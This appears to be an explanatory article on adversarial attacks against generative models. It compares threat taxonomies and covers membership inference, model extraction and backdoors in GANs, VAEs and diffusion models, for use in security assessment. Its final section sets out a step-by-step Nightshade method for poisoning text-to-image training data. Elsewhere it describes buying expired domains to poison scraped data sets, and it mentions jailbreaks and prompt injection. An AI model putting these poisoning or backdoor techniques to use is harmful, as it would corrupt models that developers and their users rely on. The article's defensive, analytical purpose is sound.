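# Adversarial attacks against deep generative models

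## What deep generative models are and which parts an attacker can reach

A deep generative model is a neural network trained to produce new samples that resemble its training data. A model trained on face photographs learns to produce faces of people who do not exist, and one trained on hospital records learns to produce records of invented patients. An attacker may want to corrupt the model's training, feed it inputs that cause unwanted outputs, find out whose data it was trained on, or build a copy without paying for its development.

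*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) surveyed these attacks for generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, the two most popular kinds of model at the time. Diffusion models have since set the state of the art in many generative tasks. Every attack targets a particular part of a model, and the three kinds do not have the same parts because developers train them in different ways.

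### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, a vector of random numbers, into a sample. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on one quantity, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's updates push down:

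$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The left-hand term rewards the discriminator for giving real samples a probability near 1, and the generator does not appear in it. The right-hand term rewards the discriminator for giving generated samples a probability near 0, and rewards the generator when that probability is near 1. So information about real samples reaches the generator only through the discriminator.

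Training alternates between the two networks. Goodfellow and colleagues made one discriminator update for each generator update. Early in training, the generated samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The right-hand term then flattens out, and the generator receives almost no gradient. To avoid this, they trained the generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead, an objective with the same fixed point.

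For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated samples. An image three times as likely under the data as under the generator gets 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game's only global optimum is where $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$ and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that with real networks, the loss is nonconvex in the generator's parameters and nonconcave in the discriminator's, and the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold.

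Sampling is cheap: draw a latent code and run the generator once. The discriminator plays no part.

### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses a record $x$ into a latent code, and a decoder, which turns a latent code back into a record. In the version that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate of the code. Training then draws $z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ standard normal noise and $\odot$ multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Writing the draw this way lets the gradient pass through it to the encoder. Training maximizes

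$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\text{KL}}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes, $p(x|z)$ the decoder's distribution over records, and $p(z)$ the prior, usually a standard normal distribution. The whole expression is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log probability that the model assigns to the record.

The reconstruction term, on the left, is high when the decoder assigns high probability to $x$ after receiving a code drawn for $x$. The objective subtracts the Kullback-Leibler term, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For a single coordinate with standard deviation 1, this penalty is 0 when the mean is 0 and 2 when the mean is 2. Without the penalty, the encoder could scatter the training records' codes far apart, and a random point between them might decode to nonsense. With it, one can generate a new sample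 by drawing $z$ from the prior and running the decoder, without using the encoder.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to data and generates by removing noise step by step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 noise levels. Noising follows a fixed formula with no learned parameters, and one calculation leads from a clean image $x_0$ to any level $t$:

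$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} (1 - \beta_s)$$

The small constants $\beta_s$ set how much noise each step adds, and Ho and colleagues increased them from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values, the clean image has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500 and the noise about 0.96. By step 1,000, the image's weight has fallen to about 0.006, and $x_{1000}$ is practically pure noise.

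A training step picks an image, a random level $t$ and random noise $\epsilon$, mixes them by the formula, and asks the network $\epsilon_\theta$ for the noise. The loss is the squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t, x_0, \epsilon}\left[\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \right\|^2\right]$$

It is easy to assume that the network predicts only the noise from the latest step. As the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) stresses, it predicts all the noise that has accumulated since the clean image. Sampling nevertheless proceeds in small steps. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats, from $t = T$ down to 1,

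$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - w_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{1 - \beta_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad w_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction for $x_t$ at level $t$. Each pass subtracts a fraction $w_t$ of the predicted noise, rescales, and adds a little fresh noise $\sigma_t z$, except at the last step. Large features of the image appear first and details last.

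Generating an image with a thousand network passes is slow. In *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, Truong, Dang and Le (2024) describe a common alternative, the denoising diffusion implicit model. It uses the same training loss but skips sampling steps, with some loss of quality. The sampling rule they give adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the output. This makes the model as predictable as a GAN generator for an attacker who can choose the starting noise.

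### Text-to-image systems

Text-to-image systems usually combine a diffusion model with a compressed space for it to work in and a way to take instructions. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) aimed to reduce the computation that diffusion models need. The most powerful ones at the time worked directly on pixels and took 150 to 1,000 GPU days to train.

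Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, whose encoder shrinks each side of an image by a factor such as 8, so that a 512 by 512 image becomes a 64 by 64 grid of latent values. They then trained the diffusion model on those grids. For the instructions, a text encoder $\tau_\theta$ turns the prompt $y$ into a set of vectors, and cross-attention layers in the noise-prediction network weight those vectors differently for each region of the image. The loss keeps its form, with the noisy latent grid $z_t$ in place of the noisy image and the encoded prompt as an extra input:

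$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \right\|^2\right]$$

Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the diffusion model. *CoCoNO* (2024), a paper on choosing better starting noise, gives CLIP and T5 as examples of text encoders. The CLIP encoder comes from a model that matches images with captions, and T5 is a language model. To generate an image, the system encodes the prompt, draws random noise the size of the latent grid, denoises it guided by the prompt, and then decodes the result into pixels.

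### The five components

Sun and colleagues divide a GAN or a VAE into the same five components, and sort attacks by the component that the attacker targets:

- the training data;
- the latent code;
- the generator or decoder, which produces the samples;
- the discriminator or encoder, which helps to train the generator or decoder;
- the generated data.

The scheme fits diffusion models too, with some adjustment in the fourth component.

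| Component | GAN | VAE | Diffusion model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Stays with the owner, unless the owner publishes it | Stays with the owner, unless the owner publishes it | Same, though large models often train on data from open sources |
| Latent code | Random vector, needed for every sample | Random vector, needed for every sample | Starting noise, as large as the image or its latent grid |
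| Generator or decoder | Generator, remains | Decoder, remains | Noise-prediction network, remains, together with the latent decoder if there is one |
| Discriminator or encoder | Discriminator, no longer needed but sometimes published | Encoder, no longer needed but sometimes published | No discriminator. A text encoder remains if the model takes prompts, and an image encoder if it edits images |
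| Generated data | Visible to users | Visible to users | Visible to users, sometimes with the half-denoised states |

A diffusion model has no discriminator because the noise added during training determines what the network should predict. Rombach and colleagues did use a discriminator to train the autoencoder that compresses the images, since part of its loss was an adversarial loss on image patches. They trained the diffusion model itself without one, and generation does not need it.

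The parts available after release depend on the owner as well as the design. A GAN's owner can delete the discriminator when training ends, but Sun and colleagues note that owners may publish the full model to show their product, or the discriminator alone so that others can test their work. Someone assessing a GAN should therefore check which files the owner has released. Text-to-image systems are usually simpler to assess because they need the text encoder to process every prompt, so the owner cannot leave it out. Rombach and colleagues released both their diffusion models and their autoencoders.

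Step-by-step sampling also exposes intermediate results that a GAN does not have. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who lack the model's parameters but can manipulate the generation process, which lets them collect the network's output at every step. One generated image can then yield dozens or hundreds of these outputs.

### How these models differ from classifiers

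Most well-known attacks on neural networks were designed for classifiers. A classifier trains on labeled data and returns a label and a confidence score for each input. Some standard attacks use that score to determine whether a record was in the training set or to copy the model. A generator returns an image or a record without a score, so Sun and colleagues conclude that these attacks do not carry over directly. The exception is the GAN discriminator, which is a classifier that outputs a probability for any sample. An attacker who obtains the discriminator can use that probability much as they would use another classifier's confidence score.

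An attacker who has the parameters of a VAE or a diffusion model can compute a substitute for a record's exact log probability. For a VAE, the substitute is a lower bound on that log probability, and for a diffusion model, it is the model's error in predicting noise added to the record. A GAN generator has no comparable score because it produces samples without an explicit formula for their probability.

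The outputs make up for some of what the attacker loses, because they carry information about the training set by design. Sun and colleagues write the aim of training as $P_{\text{generated}} \approx P_{\text{train}} \approx P_{\text{real}}$, meaning that the generated distribution should approach that of the training data, which in turn should approximate the real one. A classifier, by contrast, can work without revealing what its training data looked like.

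Much of that information is harmless, because it concerns the population and not any one person. But a developer never has $P_{\text{real}}$, only a finite list of records. If the expectation over real data in the GAN loss is taken over that list alone, the theoretical optimum is a generator that reproduces the list. In *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, van den Burg and Williams (2021) point out that a model that had memorized its entire training set would score near-perfectly on two standard quality measures, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance, because neither accounts for where the samples came from. Good samples are therefore no evidence of privacy, and Wei and colleagues treat memorization as the core privacy weakness of diffusion models.

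### Overfitting and memorization

Overfitting is a property of the whole model: a gap between its performance on the training data and on new data, typically because training went on too long. Memorization, in the sense that van den Burg and Williams give it, concerns a single record. They measure it by asking how much more probable the record becomes when it is in the training set:

$$M_i = \log P(x_i \mid \mathcal{D}) - \log P(x_i \mid \mathcal{D} \text{ without } x_i)$$

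A score of 0 means that removing the record from the training set doesn't change the record's probability under the model. A score of 10 means that the record is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable when it is in the training set as when it isn't.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, 99 aged 40 and one aged 90. A very simple generative model places a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years around each patient's age and averages the curves. Removing one of the 40-year-olds changes the probability of age 40 by about 0.01 percent, but removing the 90-year-old lowers the probability of age 90 by a factor of about 2,700, which is a memorization score of 7.9. The model still does not overfit in the usual sense, because it fits new patients about as well as the old ones if nearly all of them are again 40. When it generates a patient of about 90, it has almost certainly copied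 the age of the one real 90-year-old and added random noise.

A small gap between training and test performance is therefore weak reassurance. Ho and colleagues found a gap of at most 0.03 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and took this as a sign that their diffusion model was not overfitting. That is a fair reading of the average, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is up to 92 bits per image. An average over the whole data set also cannot show whether a few images account for most of the gap.

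Computing the exact score would require retraining the model without each record in turn, so van den Burg and Williams left out groups of records and averaged over repeated runs. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. The most memorized images were not necessarily outliers, so an owner cannot find them by looking only for unusual records. Memorization could also begin early in training, so stopping before the model overfits does not reliably prevent it.

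## Stating the threat and classifying the attack

A memorized record does harm only if someone can extract it, which depends on which parts of the model they can access. An assessment therefore starts by describing a specific attacker, because a threat like "someone might steal our data" is too vague to test. For example, the attacker might be a competitor who wants to copy the model and can buy its images but can't access its parameters. A tester can simulate this attack by buying images and trying to build a copy from them.

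Sun and colleagues provide the vocabulary for such statements. As a procedure, their taxonomy comes down to four questions:

1. Does the attacker want to break the model or to steal confidential information?
2. What does the attacker know about the model and its data?
3. Which component does the attacker work on?
4. Does the attack happen during training or when the model is in use?

### What the attacker wants

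An attacker who tries to break the model may have one of several goals. They may want the usual kind of output at low quality. They may want a particular output chosen in advance, which may be plausible for the model or unlike anything it normally produces, such as a shoe from a portrait generator. Or they may accept anything that does not resemble the normal output. The tester needs to know which goal the attacker has, because a drop in average quality is measured differently from similarity to a chosen target.

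For stealing attacks, Sun and colleagues define confidential information as anything that authorized users could not obtain from a normal query. This definition suits classifiers better than generators. If a generator outputs a training photograph in response to an ordinary request, the definition does not count the photograph as confidential, though the person in it probably would. Owners should instead list what must stay secret, such as training records, certain attributes or the parameters, regardless of how ordinary the query looks.

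### What the attacker knows

Sun and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker knowledge. An internal attacker has access to the training data and the training algorithm. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters. A partial black-box attacker lacks the parameters but has more than the model's outputs, and a black-box attacker has only the outputs. The table shows what information each attacker needs. Auxiliary information is public material that the attacker has collected.

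| Attacker | Training data and algorithm | Parameters | Latent code | Generated data | Auxiliary information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal | Essential | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| White-box | Sometimes | Essential | Essential | Essential | Sometimes |
| Partial black-box | Sometimes | Not required | Sometimes | Essential | Sometimes |
| Black-box | Not required | Not required | Not required | Essential | Not required |

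An attacker may have access that is "not required" for the attack. For example, an employee who edits the training data can do damage without seeing the finished parameters, but may well have those too. The levels also aren't cumulative, since someone who downloads a model has all its parameters but may know nothing about its training data.

The owner's decisions often determine how much an attacker knows. Publishing the whole model gives anyone white-box access. Sun and colleagues also warn that publishing the training set to explain an algorithm can reveal a lot about the parameters. Attackers benefit from choosing latent codes directly, but also from knowing the distribution the codes come from, which is usually a standard normal distribution. In practice, an owner can therefore prevent attackers from choosing the code but can hide little else about it.

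The internal level combines the ability to read the training data with the ability to change it, and a threat statement should treat these separately. Someone who posts pictures on a website that a developer later scrapes can change the training data without reading the rest, while an outside auditor may have full access to read it but no way to change it.

### From the answers to a family of attacks

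The attacker's goal and timing determine the family of attack. Trying to break the model during training is poisoning, and trying to break it in use is evasion. Attackers who want to steal something usually act when the model is in use. They may want to learn whether a given record was in the training set (membership inference), learn a person's unknown attribute (attribute inference), or copy the model (model extraction).

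The feasible version of an attack depends on what the attacker knows and which parts of the model they can access. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. A black-box attacker can look for generated samples close to the record. An attacker who controls the latent code can search for the code whose output is closest to the record, and one who has the discriminator can read its score for the record. A model owner who tests only the black-box version learns little about the risk of publishing the discriminator.

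Sun and colleagues combine components and families in a grid. The grid has no separate rows for the latent code and the generated data because these are the input and output of the generator or decoder, so attacks through them count as attacks on that network.

| Component | Evasion | Membership inference | Attribute inference | Model extraction | Poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
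| Generator (GAN) | Through an altered latent code | From generated data | From generated data | From generated data | n/a |
| Discriminator (GAN) | n/a | From its confidence scores | TBD | TBD | n/a |
| Decoder (VAE) | Through an altered latent code | From generated data | From generated data | From generated data | n/a |
| Encoder (VAE) | Through an altered input image | TBD | TBD | TBD | n/a |
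| Data set | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | Through altered data or an altered training process |

Sun and colleagues mark a combination "n/a" if they consider it impossible, and "TBD" if they consider it possible but nobody had explored it by 2021. Of the 25 cells, 11 contain an attack, 9 are "n/a" and 5 are "TBD".

The rows refer to the component that the attacker works on, which need not be the one that is harmed. The data set row has "n/a" entries, even though membership inference is about the training data, because someone who already has that data has no need to infer what is in it. The poisoning column is "n/a" for all four networks because Sun and colleagues put every kind of interference with training in the data set row, including changes to the loss function.

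The text around the grid makes the "TBD" entries look less promising than the grid does. Sun and colleagues write that only membership inference applies to discriminators, because a discriminator's output is not worth stealing. They also write that breaching privacy through an encoder is almost impossible, because the latent codes are so random.

Neither argument is convincing. Sun and colleagues themselves describe attackers who build an approximate copy of a discriminator, called a shadow discriminator, and use its scores to infer membership, so a copy can be useful to an attacker. In an encoder, only the final draw of the code is random. An attacker with the parameters can read the mean and standard deviation directly, and needs them to compute the lower bound on a record's log probability. It is safer to treat all five "TBD" cells as untested than to assume those attacks pose no threat.

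### Gaps that later work filled

The grid does not show two of the largest gaps in 2021. One is data injection, in which the attacker adds records to the training set without seeing the rest. Researchers had shown that this works against classifiers, but Sun and colleagues knew of no study on deep generative models. They expected injected records to pull the learned distribution away from the real one, but said this still had to be tested.

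*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a practical way to poison training data. Developers of large text-to-image and language models collect training data from many websites, and some data sets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the domains on such a list and replace the pictures or text there, so anyone who downloads the data set afterwards gets the attacker's material. According to the taxonomy, an attack may need only a relatively small part of the data, although the effects it describes are mostly on models that produce text.

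Truong and colleagues describe backdoor attacks on diffusion models in which the attacker modifies both the training data and the training objective. An outsider who can only plant images on the web cannot change the objective. The success of such an attack therefore shows what a dishonest developer could do, but it is much weaker evidence of what an outsider could do by injecting data.

The other gap is the recovery of training data. Sun and colleagues called this threat model inversion, but knew of no such attack on a deep generative model and gave it no column. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues were the first to demonstrate training data extraction in practice, on generative language models. They planted artificial, easily recognizable text in the training data and measured how well they could recover it. Later work on GPT-2, an early large language model, prompted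 the model with different opening text, then used membership inference to identify continuations from the training set.

Data extraction belongs in its own column, even though it can use membership inference as a step. Membership inference starts with a candidate record, whereas an extraction attacker can start without one and recover a record they had never seen.

Property inference has no column either. The attacker tries to learn a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of a hospital's patients with a certain disease. The attack fits neither membership nor attribute inference because that fact concerns no single person. Vassilev and colleagues cite a demonstration on GANs.

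### Three cases

The table applies the four questions to three organizations, with two threats for each.

| Threat | Goal | Knowledge | Component | Timing | Family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hospital publishes synthetic records, and an acquaintance wants to know whether a certain patient's record was in the training set | Steal | Black-box, plus facts about the patient | Generated data | In use | Membership inference |
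| An insurer uses the same records to guess the patient's diagnosis | Steal | Black-box, plus facts about the patient | Generated data | In use | Attribute inference |
| A company sells images through an interface, and a competitor wants the same model | Steal | Black-box | Generated data | In use | Model extraction |
| A customer of the same company wants an image that its rules forbid | Break | Black-box | Text encoder, which has no row in the grid | In use | Evasion |
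| A firm downloads a pretrained generator, in which the publisher has hidden a backdoor | Break | Internal | Training process | Training | Poisoning |
| An outsider downloads the same generator and looks for inputs that make the firm's product fail | Break | White-box | Latent code | In use | Evasion |

Suppose a hospital trained a GAN on its patients' records and published a file of generated records, but kept the model on its own computers. An outsider cannot give the model any input, which rules out evasion, and cannot request more samples. Sun and colleagues put this attacker at the same level as one who can query a model continuously, although they note that most of the attacks in their survey depend on such queries. The threat statement should therefore give the number of records in the file.

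The outsider knows some facts about the patient, such as age and postcode. It is more useful to list these facts separately and base the attacker's level only on knowledge of the model and its training. Read literally, the definition would make the outsider a partial black-box attacker, because they know more than the outputs. Attribute inference could then never be a black-box attack, since it always requires some known attributes.

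Membership can be as sensitive as any attribute. If every record came from a clinic for one disease, showing that someone was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. A hospital that publishes its method also improves the attacker's chances. One membership attack described by Sun and colleagues requires the training algorithm and a reference data set from the same distribution. Publishing the code along with the file gives the attacker the algorithm, which makes the attack partial black-box.

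Model extraction is also possible, since anyone can train a new model on the published file, but this matters little if the hospital meant to give the data away. Poisoning requires someone who can alter the records before training. This is usually a staff member or software supplier, but if the hospital collects records from outside clinics, they are potential attackers too.

In the case of the company that sells images, the competitor sees only finished images if the interface returns nothing else. Each extra feature changes the classification. If customers can choose the starting noise, they control the latent code and become partial black-box attackers. If they can upload a picture for editing, they can attack the image encoder with an altered picture. The company should therefore repeat the classification whenever it adds a feature.

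The customer who wants a forbidden image does not fit the scheme well. Evasion is the nearest family, because the customer crafts an input to get an output that the owner did not want. But from the customer's point of view the model works properly, and the image may be excellent, so the company cannot rely on measurements of image quality to detect the problem.

The threat statement should also include a photographer who suspects that the company trained its model on their pictures. Even if their motives are honest, they are a black-box attacker attempting membership inference, because the taxonomy classifies people by what they could do, whatever their reasons.

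When a firm downloads a generator, the attacker may be the publisher, who chose the training data and wrote the training code. Sun and colleagues use the term "logic corruption" for interference with the training algorithm and consider it the most dangerous kind of poisoning. The publisher acts during training, but the firm sees the effect only when someone uses the trigger. Until then, the generator can pass every ordinary quality test.

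Retraining the generator on the firm's own data may not remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived fine-tuning by downstream users.

The outsider's access is hard to classify because they have all the parameters of the public generator but only the outputs of the firm's fine-tuned version. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers can develop certain inputs on language models with public parameters and then use them successfully on closed ones. If the same holds for image generators, keeping the fine-tuned parameters secret protects the firm less than the label "black-box" suggests. The firm should record both the white-box access to the public generator and the black-box access to its own version.

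### The scheme for diffusion models

Truong and colleagues sort attacks on diffusion models into three groups: backdoor attacks, membership inference and adversarial attacks. The last group corresponds to evasion and includes prompts that make a model produce violent or pornographic images. Attribute inference and model extraction have no group of their own, so an assessor who worked only from this list would not test whether a competitor can copy the model.

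Truong and colleagues' scheme suits diffusion models well because it has a separate level, gray-box, for an attacker who lacks the parameters but collects the network's output at every denoising step. Sun and colleagues would call this partial black-box access. An owner whose interface shows customers the image while it is being denoised should check whether those previews reveal the same information.

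Truong and colleagues also describe uses of these attacks that protect people. Artists can add small perturbations to their pictures so that a model trained on them produces chaotic images and fails to copy the artists' style. By the four questions, this is poisoning, since it damages a model through its training data. Truong and colleagues discuss it with adversarial attacks because it uses the same technique of learning a small change to an image. Both classifications are correct, so it helps to check whether a survey sorts by technique or by timing before counting how often an attack succeeds.

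### The NIST taxonomy

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2) is much broader. One part covers predictive AI, which outputs labels or numbers, and another covers generative AI, which includes GANs, diffusion models and language models. Two of its goals, violating integrity and compromising privacy, roughly match breaking and stealing in the 2021 scheme. The other goals have no clear place in that scheme.

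An availability attack prevents other users from getting timely and reliable service. Energy-latency attacks, for instance, use inputs that make a model do far more computation than normal, and they require only black-box access. The model may still produce flawless images, but too slowly or at too high a cost. This clearly threatens a company that sells images, although "break the model" is a poor description of the threat.

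A misuse attack gets around restrictions that the owner has placed on outputs. The customer who wants a forbidden image fits this category, which resolves the difficulty with calling the model broken. Supply-chain attacks come through material from third parties, such as the generator that the firm downloaded. Vassilev and colleagues include model poisoning in this category, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself. An attacker can do this after training and without access to the original data, so the "n/a" for poisoning in the generator and decoder rows no longer holds.

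Vassilev and colleagues also separate what attackers know from what they can do. For generative AI, the abilities are control of training data, control of the model, query access, and control of resources such as web pages the system reads while in use. With these terms, one can describe someone who plants pictures on a website without calling them an internal attacker.

Papers define "white-box" and "gray-box" attackers differently. Sun and colleagues call an attacker white-box if they know the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues require full knowledge of the system, including the training data, so they would class someone who has downloaded a generator but doesn't know its training data as gray-box. A claim that a defense withstands white-box attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

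### The missing index entries

The NIST document opens with an index that gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.031 for model extraction. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev said the index should make it easier to refer to attacks precisely and should help companies build products that check compliance. However, a checklist based on the generative list would omit evasion and model extraction, which appear in the predictive list.

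Despite the omission, Vassilev and colleagues do treat model extraction as a threat to generative AI. In the body of the document, they list it among the attacks that carry over from predictive AI, and they include it in their diagram of attacks on generative systems. They also describe an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the architecture and one layer of commercial language models using only queries. An assessor of a generative model should therefore add model extraction to the checklist.

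Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks on generative AI into poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, with no separate class for evasion. In direct prompting, the attacker is the user and writes the harmful input. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the system will read. The closest match to evasion is a form of direct prompting in which the attacker finds the input by gradient-based or other search, which Vassilev and colleagues compare to attacks on predictive models. This form covers an adversarial prompt for a text-to-image system, but it is a poor fit for an altered latent code or an altered image that goes into a VAE's encoder. The predictive definition of evasion fits those two cases better.

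Attribute inference is missing from both lists, although Vassilev and colleagues define it in their text on predictive AI.

The web page for Vassilev and colleagues' document carries a publisher's notice, dated June 3, 2025, about an error on page x, one of the two index pages. The notice does not describe the error and refers readers to a list of potential updates. Page x contains the predictive list and the generative entries for availability. The generative entries for integrity and privacy, where evasion and model extraction would belong, are on page xi, so the notice should not be read as an admission that those two attacks are missing.

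The availability list on page x omits two codes that appear in the body. The body assigns NISTAML.016 to availability attacks by indirect prompt injection in general, and NISTAML.017 to the kind in which the planted instructions give the model a time-consuming background task. The notice may or may not refer to this mismatch. NIST (2025) plans to update the document every year, so anyone who cites a code should also give the edition.

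### Sorting by direction

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by their direction between data and models rather than by component. Poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety rules) go from data to model. Membership inference and training data recovery go from model to data. Model extraction goes from model to model. Attacks from data to data include removing watermarks, the hidden marks that show where an image came from.

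The scheme helps show how one attack can affect another. Wang and Luan cite studies in which poisoning made a model much more vulnerable to membership inference. An outsider who can plant training data may therefore learn about other people's records, so the owner should assess these threats together. A successful model extraction can also help an attacker recover training data, because they can study the copy for as long as they like. Some combinations work against the attacker. One of the studies that Wang and Luan cite found that a backdoor can make later model extraction less effective.

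The scheme is less helpful for evasion. Wang and Luan set classical adversarial attacks aside because other surveys cover them well. They mention adversarial samples in passing as an attack from data to data and classify jailbreaks as going from data to model, although both are crafted inputs to a model whose parameters stay the same. For a VAE with an altered input image, knowing the direction of the attack is not enough to decide which tests to run.

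The table shows how the four schemes correspond.

| What the attacker does | Sun and colleagues | Truong and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues, generative AI | Wang and Luan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupts training | Poisoning | Backdoor attacks | Data, backdoor and targeted poisoning | D→M: poisoning, harmful fine-tuning |
| Crafts an input | Evasion | Adversarial attacks | Direct prompting; evasion only under predictive AI | D→M: jailbreaks; classical attacks set aside |
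| Tests whether a record was in the training set | Membership inference | Membership inference | Membership inference | M→D: membership inference |
| Infers an unknown attribute | Attribute inference | No group | Only in the text on predictive AI | Not in the list of classes |
| Recovers training examples | No family | No group | Data extraction | M→D: model inversion, training data extraction |
| Learns a fact about the whole training set | No family | No group | Property inference, only under predictive AI | Not in the list of classes |
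| Copies the model | Model extraction | No group | In the text and diagram, not in the index | M→M: model extraction |
| Disrupts service for others | No family | No group | Availability violations | D→M, if by poisoning |
| Obtains forbidden outputs | Evasion, loosely | Adversarial attacks | Misuse violations | D→M: jailbreaks |
| Distributes a tampered model | Poisoning by an internal attacker | Backdoor attacks | Supply-chain attacks: model poisoning | D→M: poisoning, harmful fine-tuning |

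For a GAN or VAE, the grid by Sun and colleagues is the most practical starting point, because each filled cell corresponds to a test on a part that the owner can identify. The scheme by Truong and colleagues is better for describing access to a diffusion model. The NIST taxonomy is the best for catching forgotten goals and the easiest to cite in a contract or an audit, as long as the reader uses its body as well as its index.

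### Where sorting by component fails

A text encoder takes part in generating every image, unlike a VAE's encoder, although it seems to belong in the grid's encoder row. That row marks poisoning "n/a", but Truong and colleagues list the text encoder as one of the main routes for a backdoor. In their example, an attacker manipulates the language model so that the word "coffee" in a prompt always produces Starbucks-related images. The noise-prediction network could still be clean. A developer who reuses a text encoder therefore depends on whoever trained it, even if the developer collected every training image.

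The table has no row for fine-tuned add-on weights. Users of pretrained models often load small sets of these weights, such as LoRA adapters, to change a model's behavior without replacing its original parameters. Truong and colleagues include methods for personalizing diffusion models among the ways to insert backdoors. Wang and Luan write that attacks through such adapters often require only a few crafted examples and can be hard to detect, though much of the work they discuss on harmful fine-tuning concerns language models.

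Add-on weights also complicate the other questions, because "which component?" and "training or use?" no longer have a single correct answer for the whole system. The attack happens while the adapter is being trained, but after the original model has been released and without any change to that model's training data. The adapter's author is an internal attacker with respect to the adapter and a white-box attacker with respect to the original model.

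The remedy is to apply the four questions to every file the system loads, including the text encoder, the latent decoder, each adapter and any safety filter, and to record who trained each one and on what data. The assembled system also needs its own classification, because an adapter could contain a trigger that has no effect until someone combines the adapter with a particular model.

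## Checking for poisoned training data and backdoors

Ordinary quality tests do not reveal a backdoor, so before choosing a test, assessors need to know what an attacker could have planted. That depends mostly on what the attacker controlled. An attacker who can only add pictures to the training data has to overcome the influence of the clean ones. One who can edit the data can teach the model a second task, and one who runs the training can write the hidden behavior into the loss function.

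### Adding samples

Sun and colleagues listed data injection as untested in 2021. It looked impractical against text-to-image models because degrading a classifier's overall performance requires poisoning about 20 percent of its training set, and text-to-image models train on hundreds of millions of images.

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker who targets a single concept only has to compete with the images of that concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of about 600 million captioned images, over 92 percent of concepts each appear in fewer than 0.04 percent of the captions, or about 240,000 images.

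One crude attack pairs captions about one thing with pictures of another. Researchers tested it on a latent diffusion model trained from scratch on 1 million images, with an average of about 2,260 clean images related to each target concept. After they added 500 mislabeled images for a concept, human raters judged 82 percent of the model's pictures of that concept inaccurate. With 1,000, the figure was 98 percent.

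A developer can filter out such samples because the caption and the picture do not match. Nightshade, the improved attack, hides the mismatch. To make a model draw cats when users ask for dogs, the attacker:

1. collects real pictures of dogs with captions that are clearly about dogs;
2. asks a public text-to-image model for photos of cats, which serve as anchors;
3. changes the pixels of each dog picture slightly, until the model's image encoder represents it almost like a cat anchor;
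4. posts the altered picture with its original, accurate caption.

The third step minimizes

$$\| F(x + \delta) - F(x^a) \|^2 + \alpha \max(\|\delta\| - p,\, 0)$$

where $x$ is the dog picture, $x^a$ the cat anchor, $F$ the image encoder and $\delta$ the change to the pixels. The right-hand term penalizes only changes above a budget $p$, measured with a score for how different two images look to people. The result still looks like a dog to a human, but the model learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. Since all the anchors are typical cats, the poisoned samples push the model in the same direction. Ordinary dog pictures vary so much that their effects partly cancel out.

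About 50 Nightshade samples gave a success rate of 70 to 80 percent, and 200 samples gave over 84 percent. The success rate is the share of images that a classifier assigns to a concept other than the one requested, and it was below 8 percent for clean models. The attacker does not need the developer's model. When Shan and colleagues crafted 200 samples on one model and used them against another, the success rate was 72 to 90 percent.

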